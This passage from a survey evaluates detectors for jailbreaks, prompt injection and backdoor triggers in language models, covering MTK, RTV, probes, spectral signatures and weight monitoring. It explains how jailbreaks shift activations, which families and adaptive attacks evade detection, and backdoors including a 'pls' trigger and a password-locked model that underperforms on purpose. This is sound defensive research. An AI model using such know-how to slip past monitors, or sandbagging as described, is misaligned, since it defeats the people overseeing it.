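The formula uses only the order of the distances. Multiplying all the distances at a layer by the same factor doesn't change the score, so one threshold can cover layers whose activations have very different sizes. This also means that MTK is not a distance detector in the strict sense. A prompt could be far from everything in the bank and still get 5.5, as long as its nearest neighbors were benign. MTK needs labelled malicious prompts to measure whether those neighbors are benign.

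Benign prompts usually stay among benign neighbors at every layer, while jailbreaks start near malicious prompts and later move among benign ones. The jailbreaks that Zhang and colleagues plotted were closest to malicious prompts around layers 16 to 20 of 32 and moved toward benign ones after about layer 22. Some moved back and forth between the two groups several times.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how people make jailbreaks. A jailbreak contains a harmful request, so the model at first represents it much like other harmful requests. The surrounding text then shifts the representation toward those of prompts the model would answer. Without this shift, the model would presumably refuse.

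If this explanation is right, a detector that reads only the last layers may miss successful jailbreaks, because their representations look normal by then. The abnormality is in how the representations change from layer to layer. On two models, using the later half of the layers gave better results than using the earlier half, but using all the layers worked best.

### How good is the 95%?

On Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts. It wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that look harmful, which made up a quarter of the benign bank.

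This headline result covers a single family of jailbreaks. Its ordinary benign prompts came from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions that also supplied part of the bank and the prompts used to set the threshold. A broader test covered ten families of jailbreaks on four models, with benign prompts from real chatbot users. MTK's mean AUROC was 0.94, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of family and model. If scores were normally distributed with equal variances, an AUROC of 0.94 would mean a recall of about 71% at a 5% false positive rate.

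Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK independently in *Beyond AUROC*. They used the code Zhang and colleagues released and reproduced its scores exactly, so errors in reimplementing the method can't explain any differences from the original results. They set a threshold that should give a 5% false positive rate on Dolly prompts and applied it to prompts from real users.

| Model | Intended false positive rate | Actual rate on real users' prompts |
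|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 27% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 25% |

With these thresholds, MTK caught 96.5% of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B and 93.3% on Llama-3-8B, averaged over twelve jailbreak families. These rates are less impressive given that MTK also flagged an eighth to a quarter of ordinary prompts.

A simple linear classifier trained on the same reference prompts as MTK had a similar problem, with a false positive rate of about 20% on Llama-2-7B. Curated instructions are tidier than the prompts people type, so a threshold that suits curated instructions is too strict for ordinary use.

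The obvious remedy is to set the threshold using real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that this controlled false positives better but left some families of jailbreaks largely undetected, including some on which the detector had a high AUROC. An average over families hides these gaps, and attackers will favor the jailbreaks that the detector misses.

The choice of reference prompts also mattered. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the malicious prompts in the bank and kept everything else fixed, recall on particular families changed substantially, and improving it for one family could lower it for others. Two developers who run the same code with different banks may therefore get quite different protection, and neither could tell from the AUROC.

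### A profile of refusal

The third detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), comes from *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026). It uses a single direction in the model's activations. Earlier research on 13 chat models found that this direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request.

1. RTV finds the refusal direction at three layers by taking the difference between the mean activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
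2. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at the last five tokens of the prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
3. Three layers and five tokens give a profile of 15 numbers. RTV computes its Mahalanobis distance from the mean profile of the harmless prompts and from the mean profile of the harmful ones.
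4. The score is the smaller of the two distances, and RTV flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

Plain harmful requests count as normal here, on the assumption that the model will refuse them. RTV is designed to flag only prompts that resemble neither harmless requests nor plain harmful ones, and jailbreaks often fall between the two. In Derya and Sunar's plots, harmless prompts had mostly positive similarities, harmful ones had strongly negative similarities, and jailbreaks were close to zero.

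Using only 15 numbers also makes the distance much easier to estimate, because their covariance matrix has only 120 distinct entries. Detection was reliable with 20 or more prompts of each kind but fell to 79% with 10.

On 164 jailbreaks from one family, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. It caught all of them at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives, and 133 (81%) at 1%. The test used only 200 normal prompts, which is too few to measure how RTV would perform at 0.1%.

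Derya and Sunar used no jailbreaks to set RTV's means, covariances or threshold. But they got the idea from examining this same family of jailbreaks, so this family is the most favorable test. The results on nine other families, with 50 prompts each, are more informative.

| Jailbreak families | Recall |
|---|---|
| Five of the nine | 100% |
| The other four | 96%, 88%, 72% and 58% |

The lowest figure is for the most fluent and natural jailbreaks. It comes from only 50 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 71%. Derya and Sunar say these jailbreaks produce profiles close to those of harmless prompts, which they consider a basic difficulty for any detector of this type. An older detector did better on these jailbreaks, at 77%, but it needs examples of each kind of attack in advance. All of RTV's results come from a single model, Llama-3-8B.

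T3, MTK and RTV use different spaces and different measures of distance, and all three separate some jailbreaks poorly from ordinary prompts. RTV clearly does worst on jailbreaks with the most natural wording. We would expect this if the overlap comes from the prompts themselves and not from any one way of measuring them.

### Adding examples of danger

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, studied models that process images as well as text. They found that detectors trained only on benign data often flag harmless inputs of an unfamiliar kind. Their remedy is a contrastive score:

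score = distance to the nearest benign group − distance to the nearest malicious group

An unfamiliar harmless input is far from both the malicious and the benign examples, so the two distances roughly cancel. The score approximates the ratio between the densities of malicious and benign data. When both densities are known, that ratio is the best possible basis for a decision. However, the developer must supply malicious examples, and the score may be unreliable for dangerous inputs that resemble none of them.

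Other researchers still model only benign data. *MANATEE* learns the density of a model's benign activations and pushes an unusual prompt's activations back toward the benign region instead of flagging the prompt. In tests on three models, it reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 100% on some data sets, but this best-case figure doesn't show how well it worked on the others.

### Results under adaptive attack

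Most of the figures above come from fixed collections of jailbreaks that weren't written to evade these detectors. Such tests show how well a detector handles attacks already in circulation, which is useful because many attackers copy prompts they find online. But the measured separation can shrink or disappear when an attacker knows the detector. Zhang and colleagues found that several earlier activation-based detectors caught few or none of the jailbreaks designed to evade them. Derya and Sunar point out that other researchers had already defeated Mahalanobis detectors that use raw activations, so monitoring thousands of dimensions doesn't by itself prevent evasion.

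Both teams also tested their own detectors against adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that MTK still caught 85% of these attacks on Vicuna-7B and 76% on Llama-2-7B. The strongest adaptive attack against RTV succeeded for 7% of harmful requests.

These are good results by the standards of the field, and they suggest that it is harder to look normal across many layers than at one. But the detectors' designers ran these tests themselves, and Tramèr's comparison suggests that such tests are often too easy. Derya and Sunar leave tests against stronger types of attacker for future work. The 85% and 7% are therefore better read as best-case results for the two detectors until people with an interest in breaking them have tried.

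The 7% is also spread unevenly over requests. Derya and Sunar think the successful attacks involved requests whose internal profiles were already close to harmless ones. If so, an attacker who wants one particular answer may fail however long they try, while one who would accept any of a hundred harmful answers would probably get a few.

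## Do the measured gaps reflect danger or differences between datasets?

Most tests of jailbreak detectors take their ordinary prompts from one collection and their harmful prompts from another. For example, Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, includes "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?", while AdvBench includes "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally". Besides harmfulness, the two collections differ in topic, length, format and style. These other differences are confounds because a detector can score well by picking up any of them, so a high score doesn't establish that it detects harm.

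Distance detectors have this problem even though they don't learn from harmful examples. Their scores rise with any difference from the reference data, including differences unrelated to danger. That probably explains why MTK's false alarms rose so much when its ordinary prompts came from real users instead of Dolly.

Most of the direct evidence comes from activation probes. Probes learn from labelled examples, so their failures only partly apply to distance detectors. But both use the same activations, and researchers often test them on the same datasets.

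### Controlling for the dataset

An easy check is to run the detector on two harmless collections. If it separates them well, it is responding to something other than harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) did this for two probes on the same model. The early-layer probe separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts within a single benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.643, so it was largely detecting topic. The middle-layer probe scored 0.792 on the harmless collections and 0.933 on the benchmark, so it did detect harm, though it also responded to where a prompt came from.

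A stricter control is to build the safe and dangerous examples from the same words. Suppose a household robot receives four instructions: put foil in the microwave, put foil in the oven, put a paper plate in the microwave, and put a paper plate in the oven. The first and last are dangerous, and the other two are fine. Each object and each appliance appears once in a dangerous instruction and once in a safe one. If a detector gives every word a score and adds the scores up, the two dangerous instructions have the same total as the two safe ones:

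(foil + microwave) + (plate + oven) = (foil + oven) + (plate + microwave)

No such detector can rank both dangerous instructions above both safe ones, because that requires using the combination of object and place. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) uses a test set of this type, called PJB-2K, for instructions that become unsafe through physical interaction. It also keeps some combinations out of the training data so that a classifier can't memorize them.

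### Bombs and bread

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activations of seven language models. Each probe learned from one harmless and one harmful collection of prompts. On new prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was above 98%.

Wang and colleagues then tested probes on datasets that were not used to train them. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The researchers describe the resulting drop in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but it was much larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly's harmless prompts and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. One probe classified every HarmBench prompt as harmless.

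The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions did worst, probably because nearly all of their harmful examples were questions and most of their harmless ones were instructions. AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify them as harmless.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues next tested a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar datasets was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. A high score on this kind of test is therefore no evidence that a probe has learned anything deeper than word patterns, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words as the classifier.

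In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt but keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless sentences to break the original pattern. The table shows the share of sentences flagged by probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

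| Model | AdvBench, words replaced | AdvBench, also paraphrased | HarmBench, words replaced | HarmBench, also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The meaning stayed harmless throughout, so the probes must have been responding largely to the form of the sentences. The control is imperfect because some replacements are odd English and GPT-4o's paraphrasing adds its own style. Even so, if the probes detected harm, a change of wording would be unlikely to remove almost all the false alarms.

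The models did much better than the probes. Wang and colleagues asked three models whether each prompt was safe, and the models were right for at least 96.5% of prompts in each of four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could therefore recognize the harm that the probes had missed. This test didn't include the bread sentences, so it doesn't show whether the models would have avoided that mistake too.

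### Leaving out whole datasets

Probes trained on only two collections are unlikely to learn what harmful prompts have in common. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections totaling 105,000 prompts, about half of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of a software tool.

The usual way to test a probe is to mix all the collections, train on most of the prompts and test on the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B this gave an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then trained the probe on all the collections except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. The AUROC over all these tests was 0.912. Across four models, AUROC dropped by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

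A classifier could also use the model's activations to identify which collection a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Most of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognizing the source was often enough to get the label right.

Fomin's experiments don't support the idea that such shortcuts caused the whole drop. One experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Of the 50 features that mattered most to the probe, 14 depended heavily on particular collections, but removing all 14 lowered the average AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source of a prompt. If those directions had only caused errors, removing them should have raised the probe's accuracy on unseen collections,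 but accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Information about the source and information about harm apparently overlap, which makes sense because a collection of harmful requests is recognizable partly by what it requests. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

Part of the drop may reflect a lack of relevant examples. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on them fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when only one was left out at a time.

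Fomin's results are better than those of Wang and colleagues. With more varied training data, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench without being trained on either. The two studies also measure different things. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, while AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks prompts. Fomin found that the best threshold on the probe's 0-to-1 scale ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across collections. Some of the probes that missed nearly everything may therefore have ranked prompts reasonably well but had a badly placed threshold. That doesn't help a developer much, because they can't determine the right threshold for attacks that haven't arrived yet.

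Fomin also tested a detector that compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances from the average malicious and the average benign prompt. It was 76.0% accurate on unseen collections, compared with 81.8% for the probe. The detector wrongly flagged 7% of ordinary business emails, compared with the probe's 17%, but it caught only 34% of the attacks in one collection of emails with hidden instructions, while the probe caught 71%.

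### Asking the model to classify

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) makes probes generalize better by adding a short instruction after the user's prompt. The instruction tells the model to begin its response by classifying the input. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, which the system then discards so that it doesn't change the answer the user gets.

To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they compared several versions on three models. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, on nine collections that contain malicious prompts. The probe was not trained on the collection it was tested on.

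| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

Instructing the model to classify the input as malicious or benign improved the probe's results in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. It helped most where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, for example, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 81 to 91. The gains on Qwen were small, probably because its probe was already close to the maximum.

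The labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so alarming words in the instruction can't explain the improvement. David and Fomin present this as an answer to the part of Wang and colleagues' criticism that concerned trigger words. The rest concerned the form of instructions, and the added text is itself an instruction with a fixed form. David and Fomin therefore claim only that the probe's ranking transfers better to new collections, not that the probe detects harmfulness. The gain of up to 4 points is useful but small compared with the drops of 8 to 16 points in Fomin's earlier study.

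### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Another way to test a detector is to use safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process" (a running program). Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, which follows trends in the model's internal uncertainty, failed even more clearly. Its average AUROC was 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma when the safe set was routine requests. With the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench as the safe set, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, respectively. These are below 0.5, so the detector usually scored the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. The lowest AUROC was 0.09, for Llama with a collection called StrongREJECT.

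The paper concludes that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. It also argues that this matters less in everyday use, where most prompts are routine. That is a fair point about the overall false alarm rate, but the false alarms would fall mainly on people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, such as nurses asking about overdoses. Prompt length affects the uncertainty measure, so it may also account for some of the original 0.941. The paper leaves a comparison with simple baselines, such as length and topic, to future work.

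Better reference data can reduce false alarms on innocent prompts that look suspicious. MTK rarely flagged such prompts, but its benign reference data included many of them, so a developer has to foresee which innocent requests will look suspicious.

### Typos and Shakespeare

If unusual and dangerous were the same property, a good measure of one would also be a good measure of the other. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check this. It uses sparse autoencoders to count the features active while a model reads a text, on the theory that unfamiliar text needs more features to describe it.

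In a small model trained only on simple children's stories without typos, the number of active features rose by nearly 30% when every word contained a typo. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data contained many typos, misspelling three quarters of the words in exam questions raised the number by up to about 10%.

They also combined two signs of unfamiliarity into an "energy" score. One is how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, and the other is how strongly rare features are active. These are the averages for the small model:

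| Text | Average energy score |
|---|---|
| Children's stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Children's stories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

The score correctly rates Shakespeare as unfamiliar, since his writing is very unlike a modern children's story. It also measured unfamiliarity slightly better than Mahalanobis distance did. With typos in 80% of words, it separated altered from clean stories with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.982 for Mahalanobis distance. But a detector that used the score to measure danger would rank harmless text such as *Hamlet* as the most dangerous.

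Suresh and colleagues ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and compared the 4,571 that succeeded with the 5,367 that failed. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, while failed ones activated 5.3. Some of this difference comes from choosing the features by their correlation with success, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features in total.

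Suresh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that successful jailbreaks are out-of-distribution. But they didn't compare jailbreaks with ordinary prompts, so the experiment can't show that jailbreaks are more unusual than what most users type. The failed jailbreaks also asked for forbidden things, so if the number of features reflects anything about danger here, it reflects whether the model will comply rather than whether the request is harmful.

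The number of extra features isn't a strong sign that a jailbreak has succeeded. A detector based on it identified 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 32% of the failed ones. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, the AUROC would be about 0.74, far below the 0.999 for heavy typos. The features were more useful for training. Suresh and colleagues adjusted the model so that successful jailbreaks produced activations more like those of failed ones, and the success rate on new jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%. The adjusted model also refused slightly fewer harmless prompts that look harmful.

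### Judging prompts in groups

As with T3's coverage statistic, a difference between datasets can be real but too small to classify any single prompt. Larger batches make it easier to detect. Suppose harmful prompts score 0.1 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. For single prompts, the AUROC is about 0.53, barely better than guessing. The average score of n independent prompts varies √n times less than a single score, so the gap between harmful and harmless batches is 0.1 × √n standard deviations of the batch average. For batches of 1,500 prompts, the gap is 3.9 standard deviations and the AUROC is above 0.99.

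Mixing in harmless prompts weakens the signal: if a share ρ of the batch is harmful, the gap shrinks to ρ times its size in an all-harmful batch. With 5% harmful prompts, the AUROC for a batch of 1,500 falls to 0.55, and the batch would have to be 400 times as large to restore the original AUROC.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested this approach on attackers who try to copy a model by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. Each question may be perfectly ordinary, such as one about medicine. Their detector turns every question into a point and compares a batch of 1,500 with past harmless questions, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

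MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random past questions, y and y′ are random questions from the new batch, and k measures how similar two points are. If the batch comes from the same distribution as the past questions, all three averages are equal and the result is zero, but the result is positive if the new questions resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones. Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other, so they needed no examples of attacks.

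The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the questions came from the attacker, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth did, and 59.0% of batches in which a twentieth did (75 of 1,500 questions).

The dataset confound applies here too, because the attackers' questions came from particular sources, such as Wikipedia text, and the normal ones often came from others. The difference is partly genuine in this case, since real attackers do draw on such sources. But a batch test will also flag harmless changes in what people ask, for example when students start revising for a chemistry exam. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) warns that tests for a change in data are prone to this kind of false alarm. It proposes testing whether the new data contain substantially more outliers, instead of whether they differ at all. That reduces alarms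 over trivial changes, but an outlier isn't necessarily dangerous.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* tests for jailbreaks by comparing a batch of a model's activations with an attack-free reference sample. The test also reports which features of the activations differ. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard tests of the same type. The features it found divided the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests inside an elaborate framing. The two groups differed from ordinary prompts in directions nearly perpendicular to each other. Harmless prompts showed the same division, so the test responds at least partly to how a prompt is built.

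## Can distance detectors catch backdoor triggers?

People usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behavior. A developer can search the training data for poisoned examples, check each live input for a trigger, or examine a finished model for a backdoor. These tasks need different information. A company that downloads a model from the internet rarely has the training data, so it usually can't search for poisoned examples. A test of the whole model may show that something is wrong without identifying any triggered inputs.

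### Triggers that look ordinary

The simplest trigger is a fixed string of tokens. *Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and others that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. A perplexity filter might catch a trigger made of random characters. But Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, and one of their triggers was "pls". Many people write "pls" in ordinary prompts, so no measure of distance between prompts could identify it as a trigger.

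The abnormality is in how the model responds. Adding "pls" to a request makes the backdoored model answer when it would otherwise refuse, while a clean model handles the word as ordinary politeness. A detector therefore has to measure something about the model, such as its activations, output or weights.

### Finding poisoned training examples

In one attack from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry added a gray pixel to photos of planes, labelled the photos "bird" and mixed them with the 5,000 real bird photos in CIFAR-10. The image classifier trained on this data was as accurate as usual on ordinary photos, but it classified most planes with the gray pixel as birds.

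Their method for finding the poisoned photos has five steps.

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each class, record the activations of every training image at a late layer and subtract the class mean.
3. Find the direction in which these centered activations vary most, called the top singular direction.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
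5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many images as they assumed an attacker could have added.

Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the mean activations of its clean and poisoned images. If Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned images, the covariance of the whole class is

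Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along the line between the two means. If the means are far enough apart, this line comes close to the direction of greatest variance, and the poisoned images have the highest scores along it. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some cutoff then misclassifies less than a fraction ε of the clean images and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones. With 5% poisoning, the means must be about 11σ apart. That gap adds 5.7σ² of variance along the line, while the spread within each group adds at most σ². With 1% poisoning, the means must be about 24σ apart. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, so smaller gaps may be enough in practice.

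The method fails on raw pixels because one gray pixel shifts the mean very little compared with how much photos vary. The network amplifies the pixel's effect because the pixel alone is enough to predict the label "bird". When Tran and colleagues added the poisoned planes to the birds, the largest singular value of the activations rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

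The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main tests. In the worst test, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but a network trained on the filtered data mislabelled only 2.0% of triggered test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

Mahalanobis distance would be a worse choice here, because unnoticed poisoned images in the reference data inflate the variance it divides by, which makes other poisoned images look normal. If a fraction ε = 5% of the images are poisoned, the gap between the normal and poisoned means can add at most (1 − ε)/ε = 19 to a typical poisoned image's squared distance, however wide the gap is. With 64 activations per image, a normal image's squared distance is already about 64, give or take 11.

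*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding poisoned examples is ill-defined without an assumption about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures assume "latent separability", meaning that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the activations. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) confirmed that this holds for a diverse set of known attacks but showed that it isn't guaranteed. Low poisoning rates are also a concern because attacks can still succeed at them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied the method to models of computer code, where attacks worked every time even with 1% of the data poisoned.

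### Following the reaction through the layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) monitors live prompts for triggers by measuring how much the model's activations change from each layer to the next. Min, Pham and Sun expect these changes to follow a regular pattern on normal prompts and to jump when a trigger pushes the model toward the hidden behavior. The monitor needs only 200 normal prompts as reference data.

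1. At the last token of the prompt, it computes the change between consecutive layers, δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ, where h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ.
2. It scores each layer by s_ℓ = √Σᵢ[(δ_ℓᵢ − μ_ℓᵢ)/σ_ℓᵢ]², where μ_ℓᵢ and σ_ℓᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over the reference prompts. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates.
3. It puts the layer scores on a common scale and combines them in a second Mahalanobis distance, which does account for correlations between layers.
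4. If the result exceeds a threshold meant to flag 10% of normal prompts, the model declines to answer.

Min and colleagues tested this on 14 backdoors in each of four models. Half of the backdoors made the model refuse harmless requests, and half made its answers negative in tone. The triggers included fixed tokens, sentence structures and writing styles.

| Model | Attack success without the monitor | With the monitor | False positive rate |
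|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.6% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.0% | 6.8% | 15.6% |

For Llama-3-8B, several classifiers were also trained on labelled examples of triggered prompts, which always excluded the type of attack used in the test. The best classifier reduced attack success to 5.6%. The distance detector came fairly close to this without any examples of triggers.

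The 9.4% is an average of very uneven results. One backdoor succeeded 77% of the time, and without it the average is 4.2%. The model with this backdoor gave its backdoored response even to clean prompts, so its reactions to triggered and clean prompts were nearly the same. Min and colleagues regard the model as corrupted and leave it out of their headline figure, because their monitor assumes that the backdoor is dormant on normal prompts. The exclusion is reasonable, but it points to a limit of the method, since constant misbehavior becomes part of the reference data.

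The false positive rates are a bigger obstacle to everyday use. If 100 of a million requests contained a trigger, the Llama-3 monitor would catch about 90 of them and flag around 124,000 normal requests, so about one in every 1,400 alarms would be a real trigger.

How well the monitor works also depends on what is normal in the setting. Min and colleagues used it to look for malicious code that an outsider planted in material the model was asked to process. It caught all of it in emails, where code is out of place. When the task was to answer questions about code, the Llama-3 version caught only 43%. Reference prompts taken from general instructions also didn't transfer to emails or code.

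In a test with attackers who knew the monitor, weak attempts to evade it had no effect. The strongest attempts raised attack success on Llama-3 from 0% to between 4% and 76.5%, depending on the type of trigger.

Other detectors also examine more than the prompt. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them. A draft model without the backdoor will presumably predict the large model's normal answers fairly well and its triggered answers badly. Wen and colleagues report that their detector works on triggers that input filters miss and requires no extra model computation.

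*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study fixed triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts almost perfectly from the controls, which included translation prompts. This suggests that the features responded to the trigger rather than just the change of language. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes less fixed triggers, such as dynamic and feature-based ones, as still difficult to detect.

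### The shape of a group of activations

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of activations by their topology, meaning how the points connect and where they leave holes. It used persistent homology, which links every pair of points closer together than some distance and then gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, separate points merge into clusters, and rings of linked points form loops that later fill in. The method records the distance at which each of these changes happens.

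They applied this to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. In all six models they tested, the activations of injected prompts were more spread out than those of normal prompts, so clusters merged at larger distances and there were fewer loops. For Mistral 7B, a simple classifier that used only these measurements perfectly separated normal groups from injected ones.

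Each group contained 4,096 prompts, all normal or all injected, so the result doesn't show that the method can classify a single prompt. The perfect score may also overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers drew 64 groups of each kind from a collection of about 62,000 prompts, so the average prompt was drawn eight or nine times, and the training and test groups must have shared many prompts. Ordinary linear classifiers, trained on labelled examples, were also nearly perfect on single prompts at most layers.

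Fay and colleagues found a similar signature in a backdoor that hides a model's abilities. They trained two models to do badly on questions about hazardous science unless the prompt contained a password, so the trigger turns the misbehavior off. A developer who collected reference data from such a model without knowing the password would record the deliberately poor answers as normal, and a distance detector would be more likely to flag the honest ones.

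### Monitoring the weights

Many published models are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing base model further. If the base model's weights are available, a developer can compare them with the fine-tuned model's weights. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract one set of weights from the other and find the directions that account for most of the change. They expect a backdoor added by fine-tuning to be among the largest changes.

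Finding these directions requires no example inputs, but monitoring a model with them requires ordinary traffic. For each direction, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between that direction and the activations so far. It flags an input if any token falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it. If n inputs come independently from the same distribution, the chance that the last one sets a new minimum or maximum in one direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. The method uses 40 directions per layer, so for a model with 32 layers, this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs.

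In nine backdoor setups, the monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the answer, with false positive rates of about 1% or less. These false positive rates are much lower than those in Min and colleagues' experiments, though the models and backdoors differed. The monitor caught only 67% of triggered conversations for one backdoor whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the ordinary traffic, so the recorded ranges probably already covered them. Other trigger words gave a much better result. Widening the range after each alarm creates a similar risk, because later triggered inputs may pass as normal if nobody acts on the first one.

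Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for the directions of greatest variation in activations, much as Tran and colleagues did. This separated triggered prompts when the sample contained 313 of them but failed when it contained 10. A small share of poisoned points has little effect on the overall variance, which is also why ε appears in Tran and colleagues' condition. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their own method isn't robust to an attacker who knows about it.

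### Deciding whether a model has a backdoor

Without a triggered input, a developer has to find signs of the backdoor in the model itself. Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that many of their backdoored models were odd. The models were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by about −7.5 to +10 points.

Recovering the trigger was much harder, even for a defender who knew what behavior to look for. Searches that optimized a prompt to produce that behavior found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The best method tested, which measured how strongly each token interfered with the weights responsible for refusal, found the trigger 42% of the time.

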